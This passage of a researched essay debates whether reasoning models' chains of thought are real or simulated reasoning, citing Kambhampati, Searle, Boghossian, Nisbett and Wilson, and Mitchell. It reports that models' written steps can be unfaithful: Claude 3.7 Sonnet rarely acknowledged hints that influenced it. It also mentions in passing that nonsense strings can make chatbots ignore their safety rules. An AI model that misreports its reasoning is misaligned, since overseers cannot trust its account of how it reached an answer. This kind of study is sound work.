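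Their evidence includes the maze models trained on search records from the wrong mazes and a study of ordinary pretrained models. In that study, they fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions that the group could split into parts and check. Models trained on correct steps often gave the right answer after incorrect steps. Models trained on incorrect steps paired with correct answers got even more answers right.

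They also question whether a longer chain means more thinking. In one experiment, a model trained on complicated mazes got a grid with no walls near the start or the goal. A search algorithm has very little work to do on such a grid, yet the model often wrote extremely long searches, in many cases filling its entire context.

These experiments show that steps can help without being valid, but not how common this is in large reasoning models. In the tests with inserted errors, the content of the steps often did affect the answer.

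Kambhampati and colleagues also discuss the "aha moment" in DeepSeek's training. They argue that after a model writes "aha", the next forward pass differs only in having one more token in the context. That is a good reason not to read the word as a sign of sudden insight, as it usually is when a person says it. But the network had to compute something from the earlier text that made the word probable, and the word can make a new attempt more probable. Bogdan and colleagues found that expressions of doubt were among the sentences with the largest effect on the final answer.

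### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati hypothesizes that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training text. He told Quanta Magazine that the intermediate tokens add context that makes the right kind of text easier to predict. He compares this to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. Related words may help, but the exact words hardly matter as long as they bring up something useful.

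His group's paper has a formal version, which it calls speculative. For a task T, there may be some extra text, PA (for "prompt augmentation"), such that

P(the model solves T, given T and PA) > P(the model solves T, given only T)

On this view, training teaches a model to produce a suitable PA for each task, perhaps one that makes the problem more like the training examples. The extra text doesn't have to make sense to a reader to steer the model, since strings of apparent nonsense can get some chatbots to ignore their safety rules.

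But the inequality holds for every chain of thought that raises accuracy, whether the chain is a correct subtotal or a row of dots, so we can't use it to determine whether the model is calculating or retrieving. A better test is whether accuracy depends on how familiar a problem is or on how much work it takes. In the cipher experiments, GPT-4's accuracy depended on both.

The paper's conclusion is milder than its title. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that intermediate tokens can have a meaning people understand, but argue that they don't need one, and that any such meaning may be a coincidence that comes from the training data. This is enough to reject the assumption that a sensible chain explains the answer, but it doesn't show that the connection is usually accidental.

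### Words without contact with the world

The case for "simulated" also rests on grounding, the connection between words and the things they stand for. People acquire it by seeing, touching and acting. Shanahan and colleagues describe a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. Without access to the date or the internet, it may name France as the current champion. A person who did this would be making an honest mistake, but in the team's view the model is playing a knowledgeable person from the standpoint of 2018.

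*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (Kempt and Lavie, 2026) discusses a stronger argument by Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg. They argue that people have theories about causes, so people can reject some claims as impossible even when the claims resemble true ones, while a language model has only data. They call this difference the "data-belief asymmetry". As Kempt and Lavie present the argument, it implies that models cannot perform strict deduction.

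That implication is hard to maintain now that AI systems have proved open mathematical conjectures. Proving that there are infinitely many primes, for example, requires no physical experience. Grounding matters more for a question such as where on a river an upright cup would catch water, since the answer depends on how water falls. Text contains much of this information too, so a model can often answer correctly without experience, but it can't check by observation when the text is wrong or out of date.

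### If imitation solves the problem

Kempt and Lavie accept the phrase "simulated reasoning" and deny that it is a criticism. They define reasoning as the ability to solve problems or produce new information through one's own intellectual capacity. In their view, this ability can be purely behavioural, so a model that solves problems by imitating the steps of people who reason well is performing one kind of reasoning.

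Kempt and Lavie point out that people learn much of their own reasoning this way. Children copy methods before they understand the principles behind them, and adults use shortcuts they couldn't justify. They also compare simulated reasoning to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called fast thinking, the quick judgements people make from experience. They still consider the models' reasoning brittle, because it lacks common sense and one wrong step can spoil the result.

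For the same reason, Kempt and Lavie want to retire the "stochastic parrot", a metaphor that Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that recombine words without understanding them. Unlike a parrot, a reasoning model can write a step, find a mistake in it and continue from the correction. They worry that the metaphor leads people to underestimate the models and the risks of using them.

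Kempt and Lavie also consider the stronger possibility that the written steps describe a corresponding process inside the network, in which the model manipulates symbols much as a logician would. They find this implausible, though not impossible, for many tasks that models already solve. Their case for reasoning therefore doesn't depend on the chain faithfully reporting what happens inside the network.

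This argument depends heavily on its definition, because someone who doubts that a model reasons will also doubt that it has an "intellectual capacity" of its own. They also overstate what training does. They write that reinforcement learning encourages a logically sound path to the answer, because people rank solutions for quality and coherence. But R1-Zero's rewards did not depend on whether its steps were sound.

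Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI goes further than Kempt and Lavie. Asked whether proof-checking software such as Lean had helped with the unit distance problem, he told Quanta Magazine that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and that people don't use Lean when they reason. His answer indicates that the model worked without an external checker. But showing that the network itself works like human reasoning would take more evidence than a readable chain of thought, and OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the chain for this problem.

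### A storm, a sum and a proof

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument that a simulation of thought is not thought in *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). He imagines a person who knows no Chinese alone in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person matches symbols according to the rules and produces answers as good as a native speaker's, but still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. He adds that we shouldn't expect a computer simulation of understanding to understand anything, just as we don't expect a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched.

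Searle distinguished weak AI, the view that computer models of the mind are useful, from strong AI, the view that the right program is a mind (Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, *Searle*). He rejected only strong AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, he held that a program lacks the biological powers by which a brain causes thought. He later put more weight on consciousness, though according to the encyclopedia, the 1980 argument does not directly support this shift.

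A common reply is that some simulations do produce the real thing. A simulated storm contains no water, but a simulated pocket calculator that adds 3 and 6 gets 9, and anyone can use the result. In 1996, David Chalmers argued more generally that a simulation of something is also an instance of it if what makes it that thing is how its parts are organised, not what they are made of. This condition holds for addition but not for rain, which has to be made of water.

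Reasoning resembles the calculation in that a proof's validity doesn't depend on whether a person, a machine or a simulated mathematician wrote it. But reasoning may also resemble the storm, if it requires conscious understanding and only certain physical systems can have that. Searle would accept that the calculator gives the right sum but deny that it knows what 9 means. So the reply shows that a simulation can carry out the steps of reasoning, but not that anything in it understands them.

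The reply also applies only to simulations that reproduce the right features. An actor can simulate a mathematician by filling a blackboard with formulas that only look convincing, or by writing out an actual proof. Similarly, some chains of thought contain sound reasoning and others only look as if they do, and the only way to tell them apart is to check the steps.

### Three standards for reasoning

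Much of the disagreement comes from people applying different standards:

| Standard | What it requires | How chains of thought do |
|---|---|---|
| Sound steps | The steps follow from one another and lead to a right conclusion | Many pass, but some reach a right answer through wrong steps |
| Causal steps | The steps bring about the conclusion | Mixed: more often on problems that are hard to answer directly |
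| Taking | The thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion, and draws it for that reason | Unknown, because there is no agreed test |

Quanta Magazine describes reasoning as linking steps that follow logically until they reach a sound conclusion, which is a version of the sound-steps standard. A reader or a program can check whether each chain meets this standard. But a printed textbook also contains sound steps and doesn't reason, so the standard is better for judging arguments than for deciding whether something reasons.

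Requiring the steps to cause the conclusion rules out the textbook, as well as a model whose answer is already fixed before it writes a justification. The tests by Lanham and colleagues suggest that, by this standard, the same model can reason on an algebra problem and only appear to reason on an easy science question.

The philosopher Paul Boghossian argues in *What Is Inference?* (2014) that an inference requires more than one thought causing another. Under what he calls the taking condition, the thinker must also take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw the conclusion because of that. For example, a habitually depressed person might think "I am having so much fun", which sets off the thought that there is so much suffering in the world. The first thought caused the second, but the person did not infer the second from the first.

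It is hard to say what taking premises to support a conclusion involves, even in people. If it is a further belief that they support it, the thinker seems to need another inference to get from the premises and that belief to the conclusion. That inference would require yet another belief, and so on. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895. Boghossian suggests that following a rule of inference may be too basic to explain in simpler terms. Crispin Wright, in a reply to him, rejects the taking condition.

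Large models sometimes behave as we would expect if they did something like taking. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests, for example, some larger models corrected a wrong calculation instead of continuing from it, so they respond in some way to whether a step is correct. But Boghossian was writing about conscious inference by a person. If taking has to be conscious, we can't tell whether a model does it from whether it corrects mistakes.

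### People also misreport their reasons

Requiring reasoners to give faithful accounts of their reasoning would exclude a lot of human thought. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviews experiments in which people were wrong about what had influenced them. In one, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and said which was the best. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

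Another experiment in their review resembles the hint tests on language models. In 1931, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from the ceiling, too far apart to reach both at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging as if by accident. They typically found the solution within a minute, but fewer than a third of them reported that the hint had helped, even after persistent questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it about as rarely.

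The comparison has limits. Maier's participants explained themselves after solving the problem, whereas a model writes its chain before the answer and can use it to get there. Kambhampati and colleagues make the same distinction, citing Nisbett and Wilson on the explanations people give afterwards to teach or convince a listener. They say their own objection concerns the unedited text before the answer. Most people would also still say that Maier's participants solved the problem by thinking, so an unfaithful account of reasoning is not evidence that no reasoning took place.

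### Right for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, doesn't dispute that chains of thought improve answers, but she told Quanta Magazine that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and that much of it can be removed. She worries that a model may be "right for the wrong reasons". In her group's research, reasoning models did very well on visual puzzles designed to test analogies, but partly by using superficial shortcuts.

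Suppose a puzzle shows several coloured shapes, and the intended rule is to keep the largest. If the largest shape happens to be red in every example, a model can get them all right by keeping the red one, but it would fail on a puzzle with a large blue shape and a small red one. The model's reasons therefore matter even to someone who only wants right answers, because they determine which new cases it will get right.

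Whether a model's reasoning is real or simulated matters less when someone can check the result. Mitchell gives the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structure, which scientists find useful even though it relies on statistical associations that nobody fully understands. Bubeck considers it more productive to discuss what models can do than why they can do it. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify a proof regardless of how the model found it. But a patient who asks how two drugs interact usually has no such checker and may judge the answer by how convincing the explanation sounds.

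Kambhampati's group tested that situation by showing people a model's answers to questions they could not check themselves. The answers appeared alone, with the model's reasoning, or with a summary of that reasoning. Both the reasoning and the summaries made people more likely to trust an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The group therefore recommends checking the solution itself rather than judging it by the text that precedes it.

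Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, try to explain this trust. They suggest that phrases such as "first I identify" and "upon reconsidering" make a program seem able to judge a question. They think people defer to it only if they also believe it knows more than they do, since people don't defer to every human being either. Their argument draws mainly on earlier research rather than a new experiment. They accept that chains of thought can improve accuracy, but want to discourage people from asking models to explain their answers. Without those explanations, people would get less false reassurance but would also lose an opportunity to notice a bad step.

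The name can therefore affect how people use these systems. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against "wishful mnemonics", his term for naming part of a program after the ability its author hopes it has. He advised a researcher who had called a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" to rename it "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. "Reasoning" and "thinking" are wishful mnemonics when a company uses them before checking whether the steps are valid and affect the answer. "Simulated reasoning" avoids that problem only if it describes how a model learned to write its steps. Someone who uses it to mean that the steps do nothing, or that the model understands nothing, needs evidence too.
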